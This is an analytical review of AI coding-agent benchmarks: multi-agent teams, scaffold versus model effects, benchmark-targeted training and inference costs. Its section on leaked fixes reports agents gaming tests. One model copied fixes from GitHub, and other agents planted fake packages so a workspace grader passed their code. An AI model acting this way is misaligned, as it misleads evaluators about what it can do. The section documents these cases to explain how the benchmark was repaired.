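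| Benchmark | Single agent | Lead with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% |

None of the four team types beat the single agent on SWE-bench Verified. In the worst, which scored 44.4%, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without selecting the best one. The coding results are rough because each of eight models attempted only 20 tasks per setup. The 1.6-point difference on SWE-bench Verified amounts to two or three attempts out of 160.

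The teams also had larger token budgets, 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's according to the paper. Their failure to do better at coding is therefore more discouraging, and some of their large gain in finance may have come from the extra tokens.

Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate from all six benchmarks that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The estimate fits SWE-bench Verified and the small gains for Opus in Vals AI's test. It does not fit Terminal-Bench, where single agents solved well below 45% of the tasks and a lead agent with subagents still did worse. It also doesn't fit Sol, which did better with a team although it already passed 77.6% of the tests alone.

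Other equal-budget studies concern short reasoning questions. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five types of team the same cap on thinking tokens, and tested them on questions that required chaining several facts together. With 1,000 tokens, single agents answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, and the teams answered 33.3% to 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, single agents scored 42.6% and the best type of team scored 42.3%. Teams did better than single agents with 100 tokens, but that was too few for any of the systems to reason usefully.

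Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that one agent writes from C and passes to the next. The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, states that

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes, so an agent that reads all of C can do at least as well as one that reads only M.

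The argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of its context. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words or word pieces in the context with random ones, a team that worked through the question in steps beat the single agent. When they only added irrelevant sentences, the single agent still did better. The argument is also weaker for coding, because a subagent reads files and runs programs that the lead never sees, so its report can contain information that is new to the lead. A single agent could collect the same information, but its context would fill up faster.

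*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* reaches the opposite conclusion on two tests of general reasoning, possibly because it used different baselines. Tran and Kiela let the single agent use its whole budget on one line of thought, while the other paper compared debates and mixtures of agents with self-revision and with voting among repeated answers. Neither paper tested agents on a code repository, so the coding studies deserve more weight here.

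### Tasks that divide well

In the finance test, one agent could study regulatory news, another could read company filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. None needed the others' results to begin. In PlanCraft, by contrast, each step depends on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, which only added messages to a three-step job.

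Most SWE-bench tasks probably fall between these two. Several subagents can search a large codebase for the cause of a bug, but the fix is usually short, so there is little work left to divide once they have found the cause. A new program has more parts that subagents can write separately, but also more places where those parts may not fit together.

Searching for security flaws divides especially well among agents, because one that misses a flaw doesn't disrupt the others' work. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents, each assigned a section of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The agents with the forum found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of their flaws were in places the independent agents weren't assigned to search. Within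 the same directories, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. Letting the agents choose where to search therefore seems to explain most of the forum group's advantage.

Teams of agents can also build large programs when tests give every agent a clear target. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in fees, they had produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor. Carlini didn't give a single agent the same budget, so the project doesn't show whether a team does better than one agent.

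### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Formal proof is close to an ideal task for a team of agents. Anthropic asked Claude to rewrite Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Claude had to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. One agent can use another's lemma (an intermediate result) without reading its proof, because the lemma's statement is an exact interface and Lean doesn't accept wrong proofs. Ordinary software rarely has such exact interfaces or such a reliable checker.

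According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the first run lasted from August 7 to 17, 2026. Anthropic published the result in September. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, then repeated the feat with a newer model and a very different setup:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
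| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform for formal mathematics | Git and a shared database |
| Human direction | Occasional high-level instructions | None during the run |
| Extra starting material | None comparable | 47 proved lemmas, 59 milestones, definitions and a one-sentence sketch of the route |

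The first run suggests that the scaffold mattered a lot. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of all statements and shows which the agents can prove next. Prove2Me also helps agents find reusable lemmas and speeds up checking by storing statements and proofs in separate files. This was not a controlled comparison, though, and the later work also built on the failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the proof's substantive lines.

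The second run took about a ninth of the time because it used a third as many tokens and produced them three times as fast, at about 70 million an hour compared with 23 million. Since the number of agents rose from dozens to 1,000, the average agent must have produced far fewer tokens per hour. The extra agents seem to have shortened the run by much less than their number would suggest.

The threefold reduction in tokens may not be due entirely to the better model, because the second team started with 47 results that the first had to prove for itself. Those 47 are few compared with the 29,500 intermediate theorems in the first proof, but one lemma can depend on hundreds of others, so the count is a poor measure of how much work the second team avoided. The token totals also leave out input, which could be very large with 1,000 separate contexts.

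The milestones also served part of Prove2Me's purpose by giving the agents intermediate results to aim for, much as the upper levels of the platform's graph had done. The lead got 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each with encouragement to continue. The second team therefore worked without the specialized platform, but it still had a plan and a scaffold that prompted the lead to keep working.

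Hardware was another obstacle unrelated to the model's ability. When Martin and colleagues ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. They solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine.

The two runs show that agents with the newer model could organize a project of this size using general-purpose tools when given the milestones and lemmas. They can't show how much of the improvement came from the model itself, because the scaffold, the number of agents and the starting material also changed. Separating the effect of the model from that of the scaffold would take four runs, pairing each model with each setup and using the same lemmas and milestones throughout. Another run with ten agents and the same two billion tokens would show whether using 1,000 agents improved the result or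 only produced it sooner.

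## What leaderboards show about models and scaffolds

Public leaderboards list results for hundreds of combinations of model and scaffold, far more than any evaluator has tested in a controlled experiment. Where the same models appear in several scaffolds, most of the differences in ability between systems come from the model. Some of these differences may be due to inference compute rather than a better model, because a model's results include whatever it gains by thinking for longer. Training aimed at the benchmark, leaked answers and faulty tests can also raise scores without making a model better at other programming.

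### Dividing ability between model and scaffold

Okan Bulut, who studies educational measurement at the University of Alberta, applied a method from school testing to leaderboards in *Model or Scaffold?* (November 2026). Item response theory uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate both how able the test takers are and how hard the questions are. Here each test taker is a model in a scaffold, and each question is a benchmark task. The chance p that a system solves a task is given by

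ln(p / (1 − p)) = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty.

The left side is the log-odds of success, measured in logits. It is 0 when the chance of success is 50%, 1 at about 73% and 2 at about 88%. The pair effect is positive when a model does better in a particular scaffold than we would expect from the model's results in other scaffolds and the scaffold's results with other models. If the model effect is 1.5, the scaffold effect 0.5, the pair effect −0.2 and the difficulty 1.0, the log-odds are 0.8 and the chance of success is 69%.

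Bulut then estimated how much each effect varies from system to system. The table shows each effect's share of the total variance in ability. "Crossed" runs exclude models that appear in only one scaffold and scaffolds that appear with only one model.

| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one disclosed model per run | 109 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
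| SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed runs | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. When a company submits a single run of its own model in its own scaffold, nobody can separate the model's effect on the score from the scaffold's. The estimated split between them then depends mostly on the method's starting assumptions about how models and scaffolds vary.

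The 35 crossed runs avoid this problem, but they include only ten models and ten scaffolds. The 95% intervals are 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the scaffold and 2% to 14% for the pair. At the central estimates, replacing an average model with one that is one standard deviation better would raise the chance of solving a task from 50% to about 91%, while the same change in scaffold would raise it from 50% to 72%.

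The shares also depend on which models are in the sample. The estimated variance of the model effect rose from 1.66 in the full set to 5.11 in the crossed runs, while the variance of the scaffold effect changed less, from 1.19 to 0.85. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the model's share in the crossed runs would have been 59%. The scaffold's share could be much larger on a leaderboard that listed only this year's best models, which are close in ability.

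Terminal-Bench 2.0 offers better evidence because more than half of its models appear in several scaffolds and most runs include five attempts per task. The interval for the model's share is 82% to 93%. Bulut also removed every run in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold, and estimated the models' abilities from the remaining runs. For the 25 models that also had Terminus 2 results, these estimates correlated at 0.95 with the abilities measured in Terminus 2.

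Knowing the scaffold did little to improve predictions. Bulut's formula, which uses both the model and the scaffold, was off by an average of 7.4 points on 36 SWE-bench runs that combined a known model and a known scaffold for the first time. Predicting each score from the average of the same model's other runs was off by 7.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, knowing the scaffold helped slightly, as the formula was off by 4.1 points and the model's average by 4.9.

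### What the model's share includes

Bulut's formula has no term for tokens. A model that generates long reasoning in every scaffold gets a higher model effect, even if the same weights would do poorly with short answers. Repeated attempts, which the scaffold controls, raise the scaffold or pair effect. Inference compute is therefore part of all three shares, so the model's share of 81% or 88% can't be attributed to better weights alone.

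A factor's share of the differences between systems also doesn't measure its share of progress over time. Suppose every scaffold starts running a project's tests automatically, and all scores rise by 10 points. Better scaffolds caused the whole improvement, but the differences between scaffolds are no larger than before. Bulut also groups all versions of a scaffold under one name. If only the newer models run in an improved version, the formula can count the scaffold's improvement as a difference between models.

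### Do the two effects simply add?

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) adds a model's ability to a scaffold's, with no term for how well a particular pair works together. For new combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, this formula ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time, compared with 85% when ranking by how often other systems solved the task.

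This accuracy doesn't establish that the effects add. Ge and colleagues tried other formulas on held-out SWE-bench results. The sum scored 0.939 on the same measure, where 1 is perfect, and using only the larger of the two abilities scored 0.937, even though that formula implies that a good enough scaffold would make the model irrelevant. The test barely separates the formulas because, as Bulut points out, most of the accuracy in such predictions comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Ge and colleagues also warn that the effects may no longer add as companies train models together with their own scaffolds.

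*Coding Agents Have Converged* emphasizes the exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks depending on which of nine scaffolds it used, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The median range was 15.6 points across all models with at least two scaffolds. The paper also compared two models in the same two scaffolds nine times. In six of these comparisons, the advantage of one scaffold over the other differed significantly between the models.

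Some of these differences could arise even if the effects were additive on Bulut's logit scale. A scaffold worth 1 logit raises a 50% chance of solving a task to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%. The paper counts solved tasks, so its results could show an interaction even if there is none in logits. This may explain why EPAM's agent led the scaffold SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.

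It is harder to explain why two scaffolds would swap ranks between models, because under a purely additive formula the better scaffold is better for every model. EPAM's agent beat the Agentless scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o, a swing of 75.5 tasks. Bulut's averages show EPAM's agent about 60 to 65 tasks behind with GPT-4o, so its lead with Claude must have been only around 10 to 15. But EPAM's own three submissions with Claude differed by up to 116 tasks, so the reversal could be due to changes in EPAM's agent between submissions rather than to how well each model suited it.

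On both benchmarks, Bulut's tests reject the hypothesis that model and scaffold effects simply add up, so there is some interaction or unrecorded difference between runs. It seems to affect the choice of scaffold more than the choice of model. When two models ran in the same two scaffolds, their order reversed in only 2 of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps. The range of 30 points is also compatible with scaffolds explaining a small share of the variation in scores. That range is the gap between the best and worst of nine, while scores on the whole leaderboard run from 0.4% to 79.2%.

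None of this helps explain small differences at the top. The two leading SWE-bench Verified entries in *Coding Agents Have Converged* each solved 396 tasks, and no two neighboring entries in the top thirty differed significantly. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their results differed only on the remaining 164.

### Three models in three scaffolds

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran each of three open-weight models in every scaffold it tested, using 642 repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks. This removes the uncertainty about who chose which combination of model and scaffold. The mini-swe-agent scaffold provides only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

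| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

The spreads come from unrounded scores. For the two stronger models, the only statistically significant difference was between Pi and OpenCode with Kimi K3. Both models scored so close to 100% that a better scaffold could add little. But on 51 especially hard tasks, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 depending on the scaffold, while Inkling solved between 21 and 32. The weakest model therefore depended most on the scaffold.

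Dan and colleagues found that most of the variation in individual results came from the tasks and from chance. Of the small part that depended on the system, models accounted for about 80%, scaffolds for 9% and particular pairings of model and scaffold for 11%. The model's share is close to Bulut's 81%, although Bulut measured variance in logits and Dan and colleagues measured it in successes and failures.

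The scaffold had a larger effect on inference compute. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, with no significant difference in score. GLM-5.3, however, used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold. A leaderboard that reports only scores would not show that a scaffold halves token use. Failed runs generated a median of 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as successful ones, so high token use can be a sign that a model is stuck.

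### A coding test without a scaffold

Leaderboards can't easily separate the effect of a newer model from that of a newer scaffold, because developers usually release and test the two together. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang et al., 2026) looked for a scaffold that had run models from both before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. On METR's hardest tasks, it found only one model from after that date that had been tested in such a scaffold.

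They turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The model reads a problem and writes a program, without tools or a loop of actions, so no scaffold can explain a gain. They used results for 66 models on 1,055 problems that already had labels of easy, medium or hard. They first estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone. Then they fitted its results on the hard problems with

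ln(p / (1 − p)) = α × ability + c + δ × new.

Here c adjusts for the difficulty of each problem, and "new" is 1 for models released since September 2024 and 0 for older ones. δ is how much better the newer models do on hard problems than expected from their results on the other problems, and α is how strongly ability affects success on hard problems. The data don't determine both δ and α reliably, so Meng and colleagues fix α at several values.

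With α = 1, their cautious choice, δ was 0.40 logits, enough to raise an 18% success rate to about 25%. This gain is in addition to the newer models' general improvement. The 95% interval, which allows for the choice of models, is 0.09 to 0.60. The evidence that the gain applies to every company is weaker, because the estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.15 without OpenAI's models (both figures are before a small correction for bias).

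LiveCodeBench thus isolates the model as users receive it, so its scores reflect both the weights and any thinking the model does before answering. Meng and colleagues found that the older models still trailed on hard problems even with ten attempts, so a few extra samples don't close the gap. But ten short answers can use far fewer tokens than one long chain of reasoning, so the comparison did not hold compute equal.

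Their analysis of METR's data also shows that a general improvement can easily look like a special gain on hard tasks. On tasks that take people 15 to 60 minutes, success rates rose by 6 percentage points a year before September 2024 and 37 points a year afterward. A formula that assumes a single rising ability predicts 38.8 points a year for the later period. Models already solved most easier tasks, which left little room for improvement there. The same effect may explain part of the larger gains McFadyen and colleagues found on harder Terminal-Bench tasks, because their equation measured gains in percentage points.

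### The same weights at 70% and 100%

A scaffold can matter far more when it limits what the model remembers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. Faisal (2026) also notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score required a special setup.

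ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference in its tests of the previous model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The costs below are for the whole test:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
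|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The model did better in the adapted setup with reasoning turned off than in the standard setup at max effort. On games it solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one, so the gain didn't come from more compute. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work out the same rules again.

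In the standard setup, higher effort settings also tended to lower the total cost, perhaps because the model took fewer unnecessary steps. A higher setting therefore doesn't always increase the inference compute used over a whole task.

OpenAI had already found that the same two changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, as it reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The setup gave the model access to its own earlier reasoning, but the model still had to do that reasoning and solve the games, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the setup's role.

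The size of the improvement between models also depends on the setup. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the best score rose by 7.6 points in the standard setup but by only 0.1 in the adapted one, where the older model was already near the maximum. Coding scaffolds normally keep the record of earlier steps, so two modern ones are less likely to differ this much. But the small scaffold shares on coding leaderboards apply only to submitted scaffolds, and a scaffold that removes a serious obstacle can still produce a large gain.

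### Training aimed at the benchmark

Training can raise a model's benchmark score without improving its programming in general. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested seven open-weight models that other developers had trained on records of agents fixing issues. This training had raised their SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 points.

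The researchers, most of them at the software company JetBrains, built three new tests from Django, the project that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also used LiveCodeBench. If the training had improved the models' general ability to work with code, it should have helped on other tasks from the same project. These are the changes relative to each model before the training:

| Test | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
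|---|---|---|
| Write a missing method in a Django file | 6 | 1 |
| Complete a half-written method | 1 | 6 |
| Find and repair a broken method | 1 | 6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 5 |

Eighteen of the 28 results got worse. OpenHands LM 32B, for example, rose from 7.0% to 37.2% on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 47.4% to 13.9% on repairing methods. It failed some tasks because it didn't follow the required format. Many of the other changes were only a few points and came from single runs, so they could be due to chance.

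The tests may also have missed a real improvement. The models had no tools in any of them, although training had taught them to search a codebase, edit files and run programs. A starting score of 7.0% suggests that the original model could hardly work as an agent. Learning to do so is useful, but it wouldn't necessarily help a model complete a method in a single reply.

All seven models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and were trained on a narrow range of tasks. Leading companies train on a much wider range, and Shibaev and colleagues accept that the newest large models have improved across many kinds of coding. For example, Cognition's SWE-2 gained about 5 points on each of four benchmarks, but all four test coding agents, so these gains are little evidence of improvement in other kinds of programming. The study provides good evidence that a gain on one benchmark can be specific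 to that benchmark, but its evidence about how much of frontier models' gains are benchmark-specific is weak.

### Leaked fixes and faulty tests

A model can also score well because it has already seen the code. *Coding Agents Have Converged* cites an experiment in which models, given only the issue text, correctly named the faulty file 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% of the time on projects they had not seen. Familiarity with a project's layout could explain the gap, even if the models had no memory of the fix. The paper also found that the ten leading systems did no better on older tasks, which models have had more chances to see in training, but a task's age is only a rough guide to exposure.

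Agents with internet access can look up answers they haven't memorized. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it was credited with solving. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114 are about 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks. An evaluator who compared models in the same scaffold would have attributed these passes to better weights, and one who gave the agent more time might have attributed them to inference compute.

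When some agents couldn't download a software package that their code needed, they built a fake one outside the patch. The code then passed because the old grader ran in the agent's own workspace. The new version lets agents connect only to the model and tests each patch on a clean copy of the project, which doesn't contain the fake packages.

Dan and colleagues also repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together about two-thirds of the original set. In one task, an agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but an agent that followed the instructions would report "Sample.app". Every system they tested failed until they added the missing rule to the instructions, and then all five leading systems passed. A second engineer checked each rewritten instruction by solving the task without seeing the official fix.

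On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, even though neither can look up the answers. Earlier scores understated what the models could do because some tasks were faulty. The models may still have memorized the official fixes, though, which were public before developers trained them.

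## Do rising costs mean more compute per task or longer tasks?

An agent that does a day's work in one run costs more to run than one that fixes a single bug, so rising inference costs are weak evidence that extra compute explains the gains unless the tasks have stayed the same size. METR has the most useful data on this because it estimates how long its tasks take people. The cost of successful runs in those data has stayed at a few percent of the human cost while models took on much longer tasks. On benchmarks with fixed questions, however, the price of a record score has risen steeply.

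### Two reasons for a bigger bill

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research drew the distinction in February 2026. An AI's bill can rise because it completes tasks that would also have cost more with a human, or because it spends more relative to the human cost of the same task. Greenblatt calls only the second of these inference scaling. The two multiply:

cost of a task = cost ratio × human cost of the task.

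Suppose a programmer charges $100 an hour, and two models have these costs on a short task and a long one (the numbers are invented):

| | Human | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour task | $100 | $3 (3%) | $3 (3%) |
| Eight-hour task | $800 | $480 (60%) | $24 (3%) |

The old model can solve the long task only by making many attempts and checking them all. This costs 160 times as much as solving the short task, because the task is 8 times as long and the cost ratio is 20 times as high. With the new model, the long task costs only 8 times as much as the short one, entirely because it is longer.

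If the AI costs 3% as much as a programmer, a company can spend about 33 times as much on the same task before the two cost the same. If better models keep the ratio at 3%, though, tasks can keep getting longer and the AI will still be cheaper than the programmer.

Greenblatt expects each model's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, and much faster after some point. For work that is easy to check, Greenblatt guesses that doubling the task length beyond that point might take eight times the compute. The model's cost relative to a human's would then quadruple with each doubling, so a model that started at 3% of the human cost would cost nearly twice as much as a human after three doublings. Better models push that point toward longer tasks. Greenblatt suspects that this shift explains most of the progress in 2025, with some exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal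 level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The charts in the post only illustrate this view, because their data is invented.

Comparing models at equal cost ratios can give a different answer from comparing them at equal budgets. With a cap of $3 per task, both models in the example solve only the short task. With a cap of $24, the new model also solves the long one, but the old model still doesn't. The whole gain is an interaction, because it requires both the new weights and the extra $21. Comparing the models at an equal cost ratio of 3% instead attributes the whole gain to the new model. The cost ratio is the better guide to whether progress can continue without AI becoming too expensive, but it doesn't measure how much of a gain would remain at the old token budget.

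### Ord's hourly costs

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) examines how much it costs to use models for tasks of that length. It defines a model's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at the model's time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. The hours are the time a human would need, regardless of how quickly the model works.

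METR's total spending could not answer the question. To find the best performance a model can reach, METR runs it until its results stop improving, and sometimes well beyond that. Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its results for GPT-5, which plots time horizon against spending. If H is the horizon a model reaches at cost c, two points on its curve matter:

- The sweet spot is where the hourly cost c/H is lowest. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the curve has a slope of 1 there, so 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by about 10%.
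- The saturation point is where the slope has fallen to 0.1, so 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only about 1%. Ord acknowledges that the choice of 0.1 is somewhat arbitrary.

At their sweet spots, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs rose sharply toward the end of each curve. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its plateau began, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so its cost per task rose from about $10 to $240, roughly 25 times as much for tasks 2.7 times as long.

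Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord saw this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending drove part of METR's trend. If so, models would be too expensive for many uses when they first reached a given horizon.

Ord was cautious about the absolute costs. METR had estimated prices for the newer OpenAI models from those of o1, an expensive model. A later METR chart that used tokens instead of dollars showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. The sample was also small, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date.

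In the discussion of Redwood Research's post, Ord agreed that there seemed to be a harmless kind of inference scaling and a problematic kind, but he wasn't sure Greenblatt had found the right way to separate them. Ord estimated by eye that the early part of some of METR's curves had a slope of 5 or more, even steeper than Greenblatt had assumed, so doubling the spending there would multiply the horizon by at least 32. He also noted that newer OpenAI models did not always beat older ones at the same cost, and that sweet spots could become more expensive per hour even when they did.

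Greenblatt replied that the curves don't show the best a model can do at each cost. METR had made them by cutting off long runs early, which makes an agent that finishes late, such as GPT-5, seem to perform poorly at every lower budget. Ord accepted this point, which weakens both his observation about crossing curves and his estimates of hourly cost.

### What successful runs cost

METR also publishes data on individual runs, which allow a more direct calculation. A 2026 reanalysis took each model's successful runs on tasks about as long as its time horizon and divided their inference cost by the cost of paying a human to do the same tasks. The typical ratio for current frontier models was about 3%. It did not rise from one frontier model to the next, even though their time horizons had grown from minutes to hours.

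Among successful runs, the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer. It should have risen if models had lengthened their horizons by spending heavily on a few long tasks. The ratio probably fell because the long tasks that models manage to solve are unusually cheap.

The reanalysis also estimated how much slower progress would have been with a limit on spending. It defined an affordable time horizon as the longest task for which

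P(success) × P(cost within the cap, given success) ≥ 0.5.

The affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was uncapped or capped at 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of the human cost. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, the tightest cap is $3.75 for each hour of human work. At a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, the doubling time was 2.8 to 3.1 months.

This is the strongest evidence that rising spending relative to human cost did not drive METR's trend. Failed runs and successes that cost more than the cap both count against a model, so the result doesn't come from selecting only cheap successes. The caps were applied after the runs had finished, so the agents had no reason to save money, and some might have done better if they had known the cap in advance.

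But horizons can differ even when the doubling time is similar. If every model could double its horizon by spending more than the cap allows, the cap would halve every horizon without changing the trend. Fewer models also cleared the tightest caps, so there is less data for estimating the trend under them.

The costs are approximate because the data include only a total token count for each run, which the reanalysis multiplied by the average of the model's input and output prices. This probably overstates the cost of long runs, where most tokens are cheaper input tokens, but the estimates agreed reasonably well with the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks. Scaffolds also differed between models, but these differences would have to change costs by a factor of several to hide a steep trend.

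### Why the two methods disagree

GPT-5 is an example of how the same kind of data can give such different costs. It solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method it needed a cap of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon of one to two hours.

The gap arises because METR estimates a model's horizon from its results on tasks of every length. When GPT-5's cap rises above $10, most of the newly solved tasks are ones that take people 4 to 16 hours. These successes raise the whole fitted curve, which lengthens the horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Ord's method then divides a budget large enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of about 1.6 hours. The budget is also a cap on each run, and a typical run spends far less. Compared with the median cost of successful runs near each model's horizon, his method overstates hourly costs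 by a factor of 9 to 64.

Ord's figures still show what a company must be willing to spend on any single task to get the longest horizon a model can reach. As estimates of the usual cost of a task at that horizon, they are off by a factor that varies from 9 to 64, which makes it hard to see a trend between models.

The figure of 3% has the opposite problem, because it leaves out failures. If a model succeeds with probability p, and its successful and failed runs cost s and f on average, then a user who keeps trying pays

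s + f(1 − p)/p

for each solved task. At the time horizon, p is 0.5 and the cost is simply s + f. With s at 3% of the human cost and f at 15%, for example, each solved task costs 18%. Including failures in METR's data did raise the median ratios for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily on tasks they failed, but most other models hardly changed and there was still no upward trend.

Counting only successful runs can also make a model look more cost-effective than it is, because it selects tasks that are easy for the model. Two bugs may each take a person an hour, one because the code is unfamiliar and the other because the logic is difficult. A model trained on a lot of code may fix the first at low cost and fail on the second. The average cost ratio for successful runs then mostly reflects the first kind of task. This bias affects the level of the ratio more than its trend, unless the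 bias has grown as models improved.

The formula also assumes that checking an attempt costs nothing. If half the attempts fail, each solved task takes two attempts on average. If a programmer needs 10% of the original task's time to check each attempt, checking then adds 20% of the human cost to each solved task. That is much more than the AI costs at a ratio of 3%.

The human cost is also uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the horizon to the work of a new hire or an outside contractor. A professional who knows the codebase might finish sooner, which would raise the AI's cost ratio. Unlike most real work, METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

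ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times could matter. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the true cost ratio anywhere from about 1.3% to 7%. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than the levels here too. The trend could still be wrong if METR used stronger people on harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

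### Cheaper tokens can hide extra compute

A constant cost ratio in dollars doesn't mean that models use a constant amount of compute. The ratio is

cost ratio = (tokens per hour of human work × price per token) / hourly wage.

If the price of a token falls to a fifth of what it was while a model uses five times as many tokens for each hour of human work, the model's cost per hour of human work stays the same. The fivefold increase in tokens would not be visible in the cost.

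*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best scores for their price. The estimate combines token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Cheaper hardware and stronger competition between providers explain part of the fall. After adjusting for both, the paper attributes a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

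### The price of a record score

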